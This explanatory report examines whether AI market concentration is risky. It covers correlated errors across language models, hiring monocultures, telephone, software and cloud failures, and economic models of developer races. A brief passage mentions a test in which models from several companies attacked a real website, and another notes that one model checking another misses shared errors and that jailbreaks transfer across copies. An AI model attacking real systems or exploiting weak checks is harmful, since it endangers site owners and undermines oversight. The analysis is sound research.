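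Adding a second human opinion might not bring much independence either. Toups and colleagues also compared two dermatologists with two AI models on 656 pictures of skin lesions. In both pairs, the two were wrong on the same picture more often than they would be if their errors were independent, and the dermatologists' results were more alike than the models'.

### Hundreds of language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the biggest comparison of language models. It covers more than 350 models, most of which answered thousands of multiple-choice questions for one of two public leaderboards. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

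| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, run by Stanford University | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face, mostly open-weight models | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Helm's questions have four options, three of them wrong, so two models that choose among those three at random will agree a third of the time. Chance agreement is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than they would by chance, including every pair on Hugging Face.

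Models had more similar errors if they came from the same company or shared a base architecture, as many products built on one open-weight model do. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for these factors. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression estimate is about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points.

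If this pattern holds, the best models from rival companies are worse backups for each other than mediocre models would be. The paper came out in June 2025, though, so it does not cover today's frontier models.

Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer matched unusually often, giving the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A customer who bought both for variety would have got almost none. Kim and colleagues could find no public explanation of how the two models were related.

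Language models also give similar answers when there is no right answer. Wenger and Kenett (2025), cited by Kim and colleagues, found that different models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than different people's. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) builds on a similar finding for open-ended questions, known as the Artificial Hivemind. But two models that write similar poems might still make different mistakes in medicine, so these results are weaker evidence about safety.

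### Rejected everywhere

Hiring is a useful test because a person can apply to many firms, and one acceptance may be enough. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models score 60 real CVs against real job descriptions. They simulated up to 20 firms, each interviewing its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only $0.75^{20} \approx 0.3\%$ of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but the models' scores also tended to agree with each other when they differed from human ratings.

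Agreement also had some benefits in the simulation. When all the firms used the same model, the applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted, because the applicants it rated highest had several offers to choose from. The firms hired the best people when they used the newest model from each of five companies. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

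*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4 million applications from pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model trained for the position used their play to determine whether to recommend them. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, more than chance would predict.

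The researchers told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that 10% of people who applied to four positions were rejected from all of them. The models rejected 42% of applications on average, so if the four decisions were independent, only about 3% of people would be rejected every time. By contrast, the researchers found that the results of an earlier experiment, which sent 83,000 applications to large American firms, very closely matched what independent decisions would produce. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of the software, because the earlier experiment used made-up applicants, who probably differed less from one another than real ones do.

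Applicants received repeated rejections partly because some employers used exactly the same pymetrics model, so a rejection by one guaranteed a rejection by the other. But different models, which all relied on mostly the same games, also rejected the same people. At least one pymetrics model would have recommended each applicant in the data, so people rejected everywhere they applied were not necessarily unsuitable for every job.

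This is good evidence that relying on one supplier can exclude people, but it does not test rival suppliers, and the models were much simpler than today's language models.

### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Some questions are harder than others, and that alone can make unrelated models fail on the same questions. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong. If every question were equally hard, independent models would both fail on 4% of them. Now suppose that half the questions are so easy that neither model ever fails, and each model independently gets 40% of the others wrong. Both then fail on $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 8\%$ of all questions, twice the rate when all questions are equally hard.

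Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much this matters. (Nikhil Garg also worked on the 2025 paper, and Raghavan on the 2021 one.) They took the same two leaderboards and used a method from educational testing that estimates how able each model is and how hard each question is. The chance that model $j$ gets question $i$ right is

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i),$$

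where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the question is, $a_i$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ turns the total into a probability. Any correlation that remains after this adjustment is a candidate for monoculture. The adjustment removed much of the correlation that earlier methods had found, and for some pairs of models the remainder was slightly negative.

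The models may still not be independent. A question's difficulty can't be observed directly, so the method infers it from how many models get the question wrong. If all the models fail on the same kind of question, the method treats those questions as hard, and the shared weakness doesn't show up in the results. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by analysing OpenAI's models alone. Those models seemed uncorrelated, although they presumably have a lot in common, and the correlation appeared only as the researchers added models from other companies.

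The Helm results did not show whether the models were independent or so alike that the method could not detect their similarity. The Hugging Face models were more varied, and the result was clearer. They fell into two clusters that matched who had built them and what they were based on, rather than how good they were at particular subjects. At least some of their shared error seems to come from their common origins.

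Toups and colleagues also found that the difficulty of some cases partly explained why models failed together. On skin pictures that both dermatologists got right, the two AI models failed together about as often as they would if their errors were independent. But all three commercial systems misread some photographs of faces even though people easily agreed on the expression. Difficulty could explain all the joint failures only if about a quarter of the cases were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average, which the researchers considered extreme.

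The 33% chance level in the Helm results is also too low if some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one wrong option attracts 60% of mistakes and the other two attract 20% each, two independent models that are both wrong will agree $0.6^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 44\%$ of the time.

Mistakes in the answer key could produce the finding that better models make more similar mistakes. Suppose the key is wrong on 3 of 100 questions, and both models in a pair give the correct answer to all 3. The key marks these matching answers as mistakes. If both models in a weak pair also get 27 other questions wrong, and give the same wrong answer on 9 of them by chance, they agree on 12 of 30 marked mistakes, or 40%. If both models in a strong pair get only 3 other questions wrong, and give the same wrong answer on 1, they agree on 4 of 6, or 67%. Both pairs agree on a third of their real mistakes,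 so the strong pair looks more alike only because it makes fewer of them.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for hard questions or nearly correct answers. This makes their finding about accuracy less certain than their finding that models agree more often than chance would predict. However, the CV scores, which had no answer key, showed a similar pattern.

### What more suppliers would change

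When every system fails the same person, that person is just as badly off whether the case was hard or the models share a flaw, but the reason affects whether a less concentrated market would help. If a scan is blurred, for example, adding suppliers will not make it clearer. Adding suppliers can remove errors that come from using one company's model, but it will remove errors from shared training data and methods only if the new suppliers use different data and methods.

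The Hugging Face leaderboard gives some idea of what a market with many suppliers might look like, since it includes hundreds of models, many from small developers. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two average models with the same company and architecture chose the same wrong answer about 54% of the time. When both the company and the architecture were different, they did so about 40% of the time, still well above the 13% expected by chance. Changing both therefore removed roughly a third of the agreement above chance. On Helm, changing only the company removed less than a tenth of the agreement above chance.

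These regression averages do not prove that changing supplier would cause the same reduction. A new developer could deliberately build a very different model, but it would probably train on much of the same public text using similar methods. It might also train on a leading company's output, as xAI did with OpenAI's. A market can therefore become less concentrated without its models becoming much more varied.

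Developers also have mixed incentives to make their models different. A company can win customers if its model gets right what rival models get wrong, but most tests reward average accuracy, so an easy improvement counts as much as one on a case that every other model fails. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) examines a more direct approach, training accurate models specifically not to fail together, and its theoretical limits.

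### Using one company's model to check another's

Many developers and businesses use one language model to check another's work. The Helm results give a rough idea of how well this might work if the checker answers each question itself and flags any answer that differs from its own.

Kim and colleagues' regressions imply that two average models from different companies each get about 29% of questions wrong, and that both give the same wrong answer on about 10%. If one model checked the other's answers, it would therefore repeat about 34% of the other's errors and miss them. That would rise to about 37% if both models came from the same company. An equally accurate checker whose errors were independent would miss about a tenth. A second model is well worth having as a check, but on this evidence choosing one from another company adds very little.

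Checking could be easier than this in practice. A model that reads another model's reasoning may detect a mistake it would have made itself, but a persuasive argument could also mislead it.

Kim and colleagues also studied what happens when developers use one model to grade others. The grader gave weaker models too much credit, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This effect was strongest for models from its own company or family. The grader gave stronger models too little credit, because it could not recognise correct answers to questions it had got wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each grader against known answers for each model it will grade.

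This means choosing a checker by its record rather than by which company made it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* similarly argues that a group of models can be less varied than the number of companies suggests. It says auditors should compare the models' behaviour directly and test that comparison against the failures that matter.

These benchmarks do not measure the failures that matter most for safety. Whether two models give the same wrong answers about astronomy may not predict whether they will both help with a weapon or give in to the same jailbreak. Benchmarks also use a fixed set of questions, whereas an attacker can keep trying until something works. In Irregular's faulty test, models from several companies attacked the same real website. That suggests models can share dangerous behaviour too, but a single badly designed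 test cannot establish how often they do.

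## What do telephone, software and cloud failures show about dependence on a few suppliers?

Benchmarks can show that AI models share weaknesses, but not what happens when a supplier that millions of people rely on fails. Telephone, software and cloud companies have had many such failures, and engineers have explained the biggest ones in detail. Most began with ordinary mistakes that a small company could also have made. Concentration made them worse because a single mistake affected a great many customers at once. In Microsoft's case, concentration may also have contributed to the mistake itself.

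### AT&T, 1990

AT&T had about 70% of the American long-distance market when its network failed on 15 January 1990. *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance* (Sims, 1990) reported that about half the calls on the network did not go through. Service returned to normal at 11:30 that night, nine hours after the trouble began.

The fault was in the software of AT&T's switches, the computers that route calls. Kemp (1990), in *AT&T Crash Statement*, posted the company's official account online. The sequence was roughly this:

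1. A switch in New York had a minor hardware problem and stopped taking calls for four to six seconds while it reset. It sent the switches connected to it a message to hold their calls.
2. When it came back, it sent them new calls. The first call to reach each switch made a processor there start updating its record of which switches were working.
3. A flaw in the program left that processor vulnerable for several seconds. If two calls from New York arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other, they damaged its data and it had to restart.
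4. A backup processor took over, but it had the same flaw, and another pair of calls could knock it out too. Processors in other switches then failed the same way, and the trouble spread across the country.

The flaw came in an update meant to help switches reach a backup signalling network faster. AT&T had loaded the update into all 114 switches in mid-December, according to *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990).

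According to BTW Media, the records do not support any single audited total or confirmed dollar loss from the failure. If AT&T's share of calls matched its share of the market, the country lost about 35% of its long-distance calls over the whole failure. The loss was higher in the first three hours, when well over half of the calls on AT&T's network failed.

MCI and Sprint, AT&T's main rivals, used the same new switching technology and had no problems. The Pacific Stock Exchange, whose system was designed to switch to another carrier, had little interruption. Ordinary customers could also switch by dialling a five-digit code, but AT&T's operators refused to give out the codes, saying that they didn't know them and that company policy forbade it. The rivals, with about 30% of the market, could not have carried all of AT&T's failed calls, which would have more than doubled their traffic.

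Engineers stabilised the network by suspending signalling traffic on the backup links, and the next day they restored the old program. A smaller company could easily have made the same programming mistake, so AT&T's market share explains how many people the failure affected rather than why it happened. Splitting AT&T up would have helped only if the new companies had run different software. AT&T could have got some of the same protection by leaving the old program in half its switches. Trying the update in a few switches first might not have helped, because the flaw caused no such failure for about a month.

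### Was Windows too popular to be safe?

Seven security experts argued in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) that widespread dependence on Microsoft's software was itself a security risk. Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002, so a worm that could break into one computer could break into nearly all of them. Two recent worms, Nimda and Slammer, had already spread this way on a large scale.

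In their paper, Geer and colleagues warned that spare computers don't help against an attack that can reach them all if they share a weakness, so protection requires different kinds of computer. They also blamed Microsoft for making its products hard to replace and too complex for anyone to check fully. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in any critical industry or government.

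The publisher was a trade association that had long opposed Microsoft in antitrust cases, though it said the experts had reached their conclusions independently. Geer lost his job at @Stake, a security company that had Microsoft as a major client. The NZ Herald pointed out that his departure brought the argument far more attention than the paper might have received alone.

Critics thought the paper confused popularity with monoculture. Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* quotes the analyst Michael Gartenberg, who said hackers would attack any popular system and Macs had plenty of viruses when Apple's market share was higher. Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed that the monoculture was a security risk but found the paper unsatisfactory.

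Gartenberg was right that a rare system isn't necessarily well built. But if attackers prefer popular systems, that is a disadvantage of having one system so popular. If users were split between two systems, someone who wanted to reach everybody would have to attack both. A determined attacker might do that, since the Nimda worm already used five separate weaknesses.

The 50% limit would also have done less than its supporters claimed. Suppose each computer infected by a worm contacts ten others before somebody cleans it. Early in an outbreak, it will infect an average of 9.5 of them if 95% of computers are vulnerable, or five if half are. The worm spreads exponentially either way. The main benefit of the limit is that the half that are not vulnerable would keep working.

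Microsoft later added diversity without losing customers. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that the company added code-scrambling to Windows Vista, so that an attack that worked on one copy would be less likely to work on the next. Geer called the new direction "total vindication", but it also weakened his case for limiting Microsoft's share, because it showed that one supplier can make its copies differ in ways that matter for security.

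### CrowdStrike, 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software to large organisations. On 19 July 2024, one of its updates crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, but the crash disrupted hospitals and airlines. A regulator who measured concentration by counting computers would have missed the danger, because it depended on which organisations used the same product.

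CrowdStrike's software runs in the kernel, the innermost part of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sends it small files that describe new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of file expected 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because every earlier file of this type, including those in the tests, accepted anything in the 21st place. The new file checked for a specific value there, so the software tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

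The file was available for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected. CrowdStrike had not been releasing these files in stages, and began to do so only after the outage. If it had first sent the file to 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, and waited before sending it to the rest, only about 85,000 would have crashed.

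Withdrawing the file did not repair computers already stuck in a loop of crashing and restarting. Ten days later, CrowdStrike said about 99% as many of its Windows installations were online as before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the figure cannot show whether the last computers had recovered. Delta Air Lines put its losses at $500 million, but it was seeking damages at the time.

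Concentration widened the damage from the CrowdStrike failure, though it did not cause the mismatch between 20 and 21 inputs. Speed also widened the damage, but it is part of what customers pay for. If CrowdStrike releases its files more slowly, a bad file will do less harm, but customers will wait longer for protection against a new attack.

### Microsoft's stolen key

In the most worrying of these cases, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email at 22 organisations in May and June 2023, including the accounts of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They caused no outage, but took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and outside experts, found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the attack was preventable.

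The hackers had a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft used to confirm that users had logged in. The key dated from 2016 and was meant for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let it open essentially any mailbox on Microsoft's Exchange Online service, including those of businesses and governments. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But that year, after a large cloud outage, it stopped replacing such keys by hand, and it had not finished building an automatic system. A company that worries mainly about outages can therefore make a less visible failure more likely.

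The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, using its own alert called Big Yellow Taxi. The alert used records of who had opened each mailbox, and Microsoft supplied those records only to customers on a more expensive plan. The hackers had access to some accounts for at least six weeks.

Once Microsoft understood the problem, it cancelled the key and closed the flaw within days. But when the board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key. It had also left a mistaken explanation on its website for more than six months.

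The board blamed a corporate culture that gave security too low a priority. It is less clear whether Microsoft's dominance had encouraged that culture. Customers who find it hard to leave can't put much pressure on a supplier, as Geer and colleagues had argued. But size alone does not explain the failure, because Google and Amazon are also enormous, and the board found that other big cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, kept a record of many of the credentials it issued, which makes a forged one easier to spot.

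Dominance does explain why the key was worth stealing, but Microsoft could have limited the damage without losing any customers by using a different key for each one. The board also recommended less variety in the programs that Microsoft's services used to check credentials. Having several made it harder to check credentials correctly and slower to fix the flaw. Variety limits how far a fault can spread, but it also means there are more versions to get right.

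### Three outages in a month

Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare all had major outages in the autumn of 2025. Amazon and Microsoft are two of the three companies that dominate the world's cloud market, and Cloudflare protects websites and helps them load faster.

| | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Microsoft Azure | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 19–20 October | 29–30 October | 18 November |
| What went wrong | A timing fault left a database service without an internet address | A faulty configuration change | A change in permissions doubled the size of a file |
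| How it spread | Through other services that used the database | Through a global network for delivering web traffic | Through copies of the file on every machine |
| Duration | 14 h 32 min | 8 h 20 min | 5 h 46 min |

All three companies had plenty of spare equipment. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that three copies of a program, in separate locations, kept the database's address up to date. One copy was running late and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. Another then deleted the old set because it was out of date, which left the database with no address. The copies were supposed to protect each other, but the way they interacted caused the failure.

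Amazon had restored the address by 2:25 in the morning, less than three hours after the failure began, but most of the outage came from what followed. The system that manages Amazon's servers had a backlog it could not clear, and engineers had no established procedure for fixing it. For part of the night, customers could not open a support request. The internet company Ookla counted more than 17 million user reports about 3,500 organisations, according to *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*. These reports show how widely people noticed the outage but do not measure their losses.

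Azure's delivery network had more than 110 clusters of machines, arranged in an inner ring and an outer ring that could take over from the inner one (SiliconANGLE, 2025). This backup did not help because the bad configuration spread worldwide. Parametrix's *Azure AFD Outage* (2025) gives the outage's start and end times. Microsoft restored the service gradually to avoid overloading it, and blocked further configuration changes until 5 November. It now considers about 10 minutes a practical target for recovering from such a fault.

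Cloudflare's oversized file came from its system for spotting bots. The file exceeded a limit in the software that handled traffic, and the software crashed. Within minutes, ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors the internet, saw errors at many of the services that used Cloudflare. Engadget's *Cloudflare outage was not caused by a cyber attack* reports that the company lost time because it first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. Another Cloudflare outage followed on 5 December.

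Using more suppliers makes a product more reliable if it can run on any one of them, but less reliable if it needs them all. A product that stored its data with Amazon, used Microsoft for log-ins and relied on Cloudflare for delivery could have gone down in all three outages, for up to 28 hours and 38 minutes in total. A product that could run entirely on either Amazon or Microsoft could have stayed up through both companies' outages, because they were nine days apart.

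### Free code can have the same weakness

Some of the worst single points of failure in software have had no particular owner. Thousands of competing companies may use the same piece of free code, and each can leave others to maintain it.

OpenSSL is a free program that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt traffic in 2014, when it had only one full-time developer. In April of that year, researchers revealed a two-year-old flaw in it called Heartbleed. Anyone could send a server a short message labeled as much longer, and the server would fill the gap in its reply with whatever was next in its memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. About half a million websites were vulnerable.

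Log4Shell, made public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a free tool that Java programs use to keep records of what they do. An attacker could take over a computer by getting it to record a particular line of text. The volunteers who maintained Log4j published a fix quickly, but every organisation then had to find its own copies, many of them inside software from other companies. Reviewers for the US government expected in 2022 that some vulnerable copies would stay in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

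XZ Utils, a free compression tool included in most versions of Linux, had essentially one maintainer. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning his trust, then in early 2024 added a backdoor that could have given its creator control of a huge number of servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it after noticing that logins took about half a second too long. By then the backdoor had reached only test versions and a few frequently updated releases of Linux.

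XZ's openness allowed one stranger to insert the backdoor and another, Freund, to track it down. But Freund found it because he was curious about a small delay, which is not a dependable way to protect the world's servers. Breaking up large companies would not have prevented any of these three failures, because the companies had all chosen the same component.

### What large suppliers do better

Slammer spread in 2003 because many users had not installed a fix that had been available for six months. Twenty years later, Microsoft fixed the flaw in its email service for all customers without their having to install anything. Being able to do this is probably the clearest safety advantage of a large supplier. No single supplier could fix Log4Shell for everyone, so many organizations had to find and update the affected software themselves.

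Large suppliers can also afford far more security staff. Microsoft drew up 46 theories about how the key was stolen and assigned teams to investigate each one. A hospital's computer department could never do that, although Microsoft still did not find the answer.

Large suppliers may well be more reliable than their customers would be alone. If AWS's October failure had been its only one that year, and a customer had been down throughout, AWS would still have been available to that customer 99.83% of the time. A company whose own server is down for one day a year has 99.73% availability. Customers rarely publish their own downtime, so there is no good way to check how they would have done alone. AT&T's record also suggests that large suppliers can be reliable. *All Circuits are Busy Now*, a case study of the 1990 failure, describes it as one of the few problems ever to hit the company's long-distance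 network so severely, and credits extensive testing and careful attention to hardware for that record.

IDM's *Why cloud service outages ripple across the internet* cites industry data suggesting that outages may be getting rarer but more expensive. More than half of major outages now cost over $100,000, and about one in five costs more than $1 million. This fits the hundred-hospitals calculation, in which simultaneous failures do more harm than the same number spread out. But costs could also be rising because businesses now do more online, regardless of which suppliers they use.

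### What carries over to AI

An AI developer can guard against outages as a cloud company does, by releasing changes in stages, keeping the last working version ready and preventing a fault in one region from spreading to others. Customers can arrange a second supplier and practise switching to it.

Staged release is much less effective at catching a flaw in a model's judgement. CrowdStrike's file would have crashed the first few computers almost at once. But suppose a model for reading scans normally misses 2% of tumours and a new version misses 4%. A hospital trying the new version first would need about 400 confirmed tumours to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, which would take eight months at 50 tumours a month. Anthropic's routing error in 2025 was similarly hard to spot.

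Combining results from many hospitals would speed this up only if the supplier knew which answers were wrong, and a hospital may not find out about a missed tumour for years. The State Department's alert suggests another precaution, that customers run their own checks instead of relying on the supplier's. A hospital could regularly test the model on old scans with known diagnoses. To investigate a problem, it would also need records of which version of the model read each scan, and these should come as standard.

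The argument about Windows applies only partly to AI models. A jailbreak that works on one copy of a model will often work on the others, much as a worm could use the same flaw in every copy of Windows. Microsoft could reduce this risk by scrambling the layout of its code without changing what Windows did, but nobody has an equally simple way to give each copy of a model different weaknesses and the same abilities.

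Restoring an earlier version also repairs less of the damage when an AI model fails. When AT&T restored its old program, people could make calls again the next day. A developer can restore an old model just as easily, but patients whose tumours the new model missed will have gone home believing they are well, and somebody will have to find them and reread their scans.

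## Does competition among developers make them take more risk, or less?

Critics say the pressure to make a profit leads AI developers to take too little care. Researchers have built formal models of that pressure since 2013, and in nearly all of them a developer with a rival takes more risk than one without. The researchers disagree about whether adding more rivals increases the risk further.

### Three kinds of profit pressure

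"Profit pressure" can mean at least three things. One is an externality. A developer pays for only part of any damage its model does to outsiders, which gives it an incentive to take risks that fall on other people. A monopolist would have the same incentive.

However, a developer doesn't get the full benefit of its model either, and that can make it too cautious. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, began with a single developer deciding whether to release a model that might be unsafe. Suppose a safe model would earn the developer $1 billion and be worth another $3 billion to its users, while an unsafe one would do $40 billion of damage. For society, release is worthwhile if the chance that the model is unsafe is below $4/44$, or about 9%. If the developer would have to pay only $4 billion of the damage, it will accept a risk of up to 20%. If it would have to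 pay the whole $40 billion, it will not accept more than 2.4%, because it would bear all the harm and receive only a quarter of the benefit. Its choice matches society's when its liability is

$$L = \frac{D}{1 + C},$$

where $D$ is the damage and $C$ the benefit to users, both as multiples of the developer's profit. In this example, the right liability is $10 billion. In a real catastrophe, the developer would probably pay far too little, since a company cannot pay more than it owns.

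The prize for finishing first creates a different kind of pressure, which exists only if another developer might finish first. A lone developer can spend another six months on testing and still have the whole market afterwards.

Developers may also be impatient for revenue. Money this year is worth more than the same amount next year, and a company with heavy debts may not last until next year. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI start-ups, despite their high valuations, probably feel pressure to survive as well as to win. A monopolist can be impatient too, but rivals add to the pressure if they take revenue a company needs to survive.

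### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) focuses on the prize for arriving first. In its model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ measures the enmity between teams.

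Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and it values winning at $se$ more than losing. But it also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen $1/n$ of the time. The gain and the loss balance when

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

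With more teams, each one is less likely to win without taking risks, so it has less to lose by taking them, and safety falls. If $\mu$, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, is large enough, capability mostly decides the winner and the teams do not cut safety at all.

Here is the chance of disaster in their model when $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$, so that losing to another team is as bad as a disaster:

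| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams can lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability and $\mu = 10$, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

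In the table, risk also rises as teams learn more about each other, which suggests that secrecy is safer. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) showed that this result depends on the original model's extreme assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. The paper models a race between two teams in which luck also matters, and varies how decisive a small lead is. Teams that discover they are far apart can relax, but teams that discover they are close may start a race to the bottom. Making every team's capability public is more dangerous than keeping it private only if a small lead is highly decisive, and when it is less decisive, openness is often safer.

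Emery and colleagues also modelled races in which the losing team's AI could cause a disaster. The more the overall risk depended on the loser, the more dangerous the race became. This is because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which cut more corners, and because each team can rely on the other to provide safety.

Frontier developers can compare their public models on the same benchmarks, and since early 2024 the top model has typically kept its place for only about seven weeks. Developers therefore mostly learn that they are close to their rivals, and information about rivals does the most harm when the race is close. But a seven-week lead probably doesn't decide much. That would change if models became able to improve themselves and a short lead could become permanent, as Vipra and Korinek feared.

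### How long would a developer wait?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) combines impatience and the prize with a different externality, the harm that a catastrophe at one developer would do to its rivals' businesses. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making models more capable and serving customers. Slowing down gives safety research more time to make each later step less dangerous.

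Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard $H$, where the chance of a catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$. Let $V$ be the amount by which $H$ would fall if every developer took another month. If only one of $N$ developers does so, it removes $V/N$ of the hazard, but it has two costs to weigh against this:

- It receives its profits a month later, which costs $r$.
- Its odds of winning the prize get worse, which costs $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$. Here $\kappa$ is the effect of a month's lead on the odds, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

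The developer accepts the delay only if $V/N$ is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying by $N$ gives

$$V \geq Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

The right-hand side is the developer's hurdle. Gan sets $r$ at 0.25% a month, and sets $\kappa$ at 0.075, so that a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. The prize is worth three times the business each developer keeps if it survives without winning, so $\pi = 3/(3 + N)$.

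| | $Nr$ (% a month) | $\kappa(N-1)\pi$ (% a month) | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four developers | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule for all three | – | – | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

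At a hurdle of 8.3%, three racing developers would refuse to delay another month even if a delay by all of them would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 74%. The chance would have to fall to about 73% for them to agree.

The common rule sets one research share for all developers, chosen to maximise their combined value. Its hurdle is much lower because somebody will win the prize whatever the pace, so the industry as a whole gains nothing by hurrying to win it. A single developer would be equally patient, since the formula reduces to $r$ when $N = 1$. But neither the common rule nor a single developer counts harm to outsiders, so the 6% risk they accept could still be far more than the public would accept.

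### Where Gan's numbers come from

The 75% for three developers is an assumption. Gan took it, the 18 months and the number of companies from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that three racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability, and chose $\kappa$ to produce that share. The model therefore shows only that two developers would race less and four would race more if three raced this fast, not that three would.

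The results are less dramatic if the starting assumption is a 25% chance of catastrophe. The hurdle for three developers is then 1.7% a month, and a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%. Removing the race for the prize closes 69% of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 91% in the main case. Both percentages would be lower if Gan had first made each developer count all the hazard it adds, because the race and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects. Averaged over both orders of removal, the race explains 44% of the gap in the milder case and 65% in the main one.

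The calibration fails if the risk in a very fast takeoff is assumed to be below about 12%, because impatience and indifference to rivals' losses would then push developers past the assumed pace even with no prize for speed. According to Gan, surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. Gan argues, reasonably, that the risk in a very fast takeoff should be higher than the risk in general. But somebody who thinks the risk is 10% even in a very fast takeoff cannot use these results to blame the contest for developers' speed.

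Gan's main case also assumes that adding developers does not in itself add danger. At any given pace, four developers create the same total hazard as two, because each one's share is smaller. This helps isolate the effect on incentives, but it is unrealistic, since OpenAI's models do not become safer when Meta builds its own.

Gan therefore also tried fixing the hazard per developer. The hurdles are then about 7.5% a month for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Five developers would race at the same pace as two but create two and a half times as much hazard. Total risk still rises with each developer Gan adds, up to five. Beyond three, most of the increase comes from having more places where something can go wrong, since each developer is no more reckless than before.

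In Gan's model, requiring more safety research does not stop the race either. If every developer had to use 25% of its computing power for safety, racing developers would use all the rest for capability. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same share for safety. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies promised safety controls and audits in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it could lower the risk somewhat but would not slow the companies down.

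### When only one developer slows down

Suppose one of the three developers in Gan's model cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the level a common rule would set. The other two then cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is only about 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Most of the fall comes from having one fewer developer in the race, because the chance would still have fallen to about 61% if the other two had not reacted.

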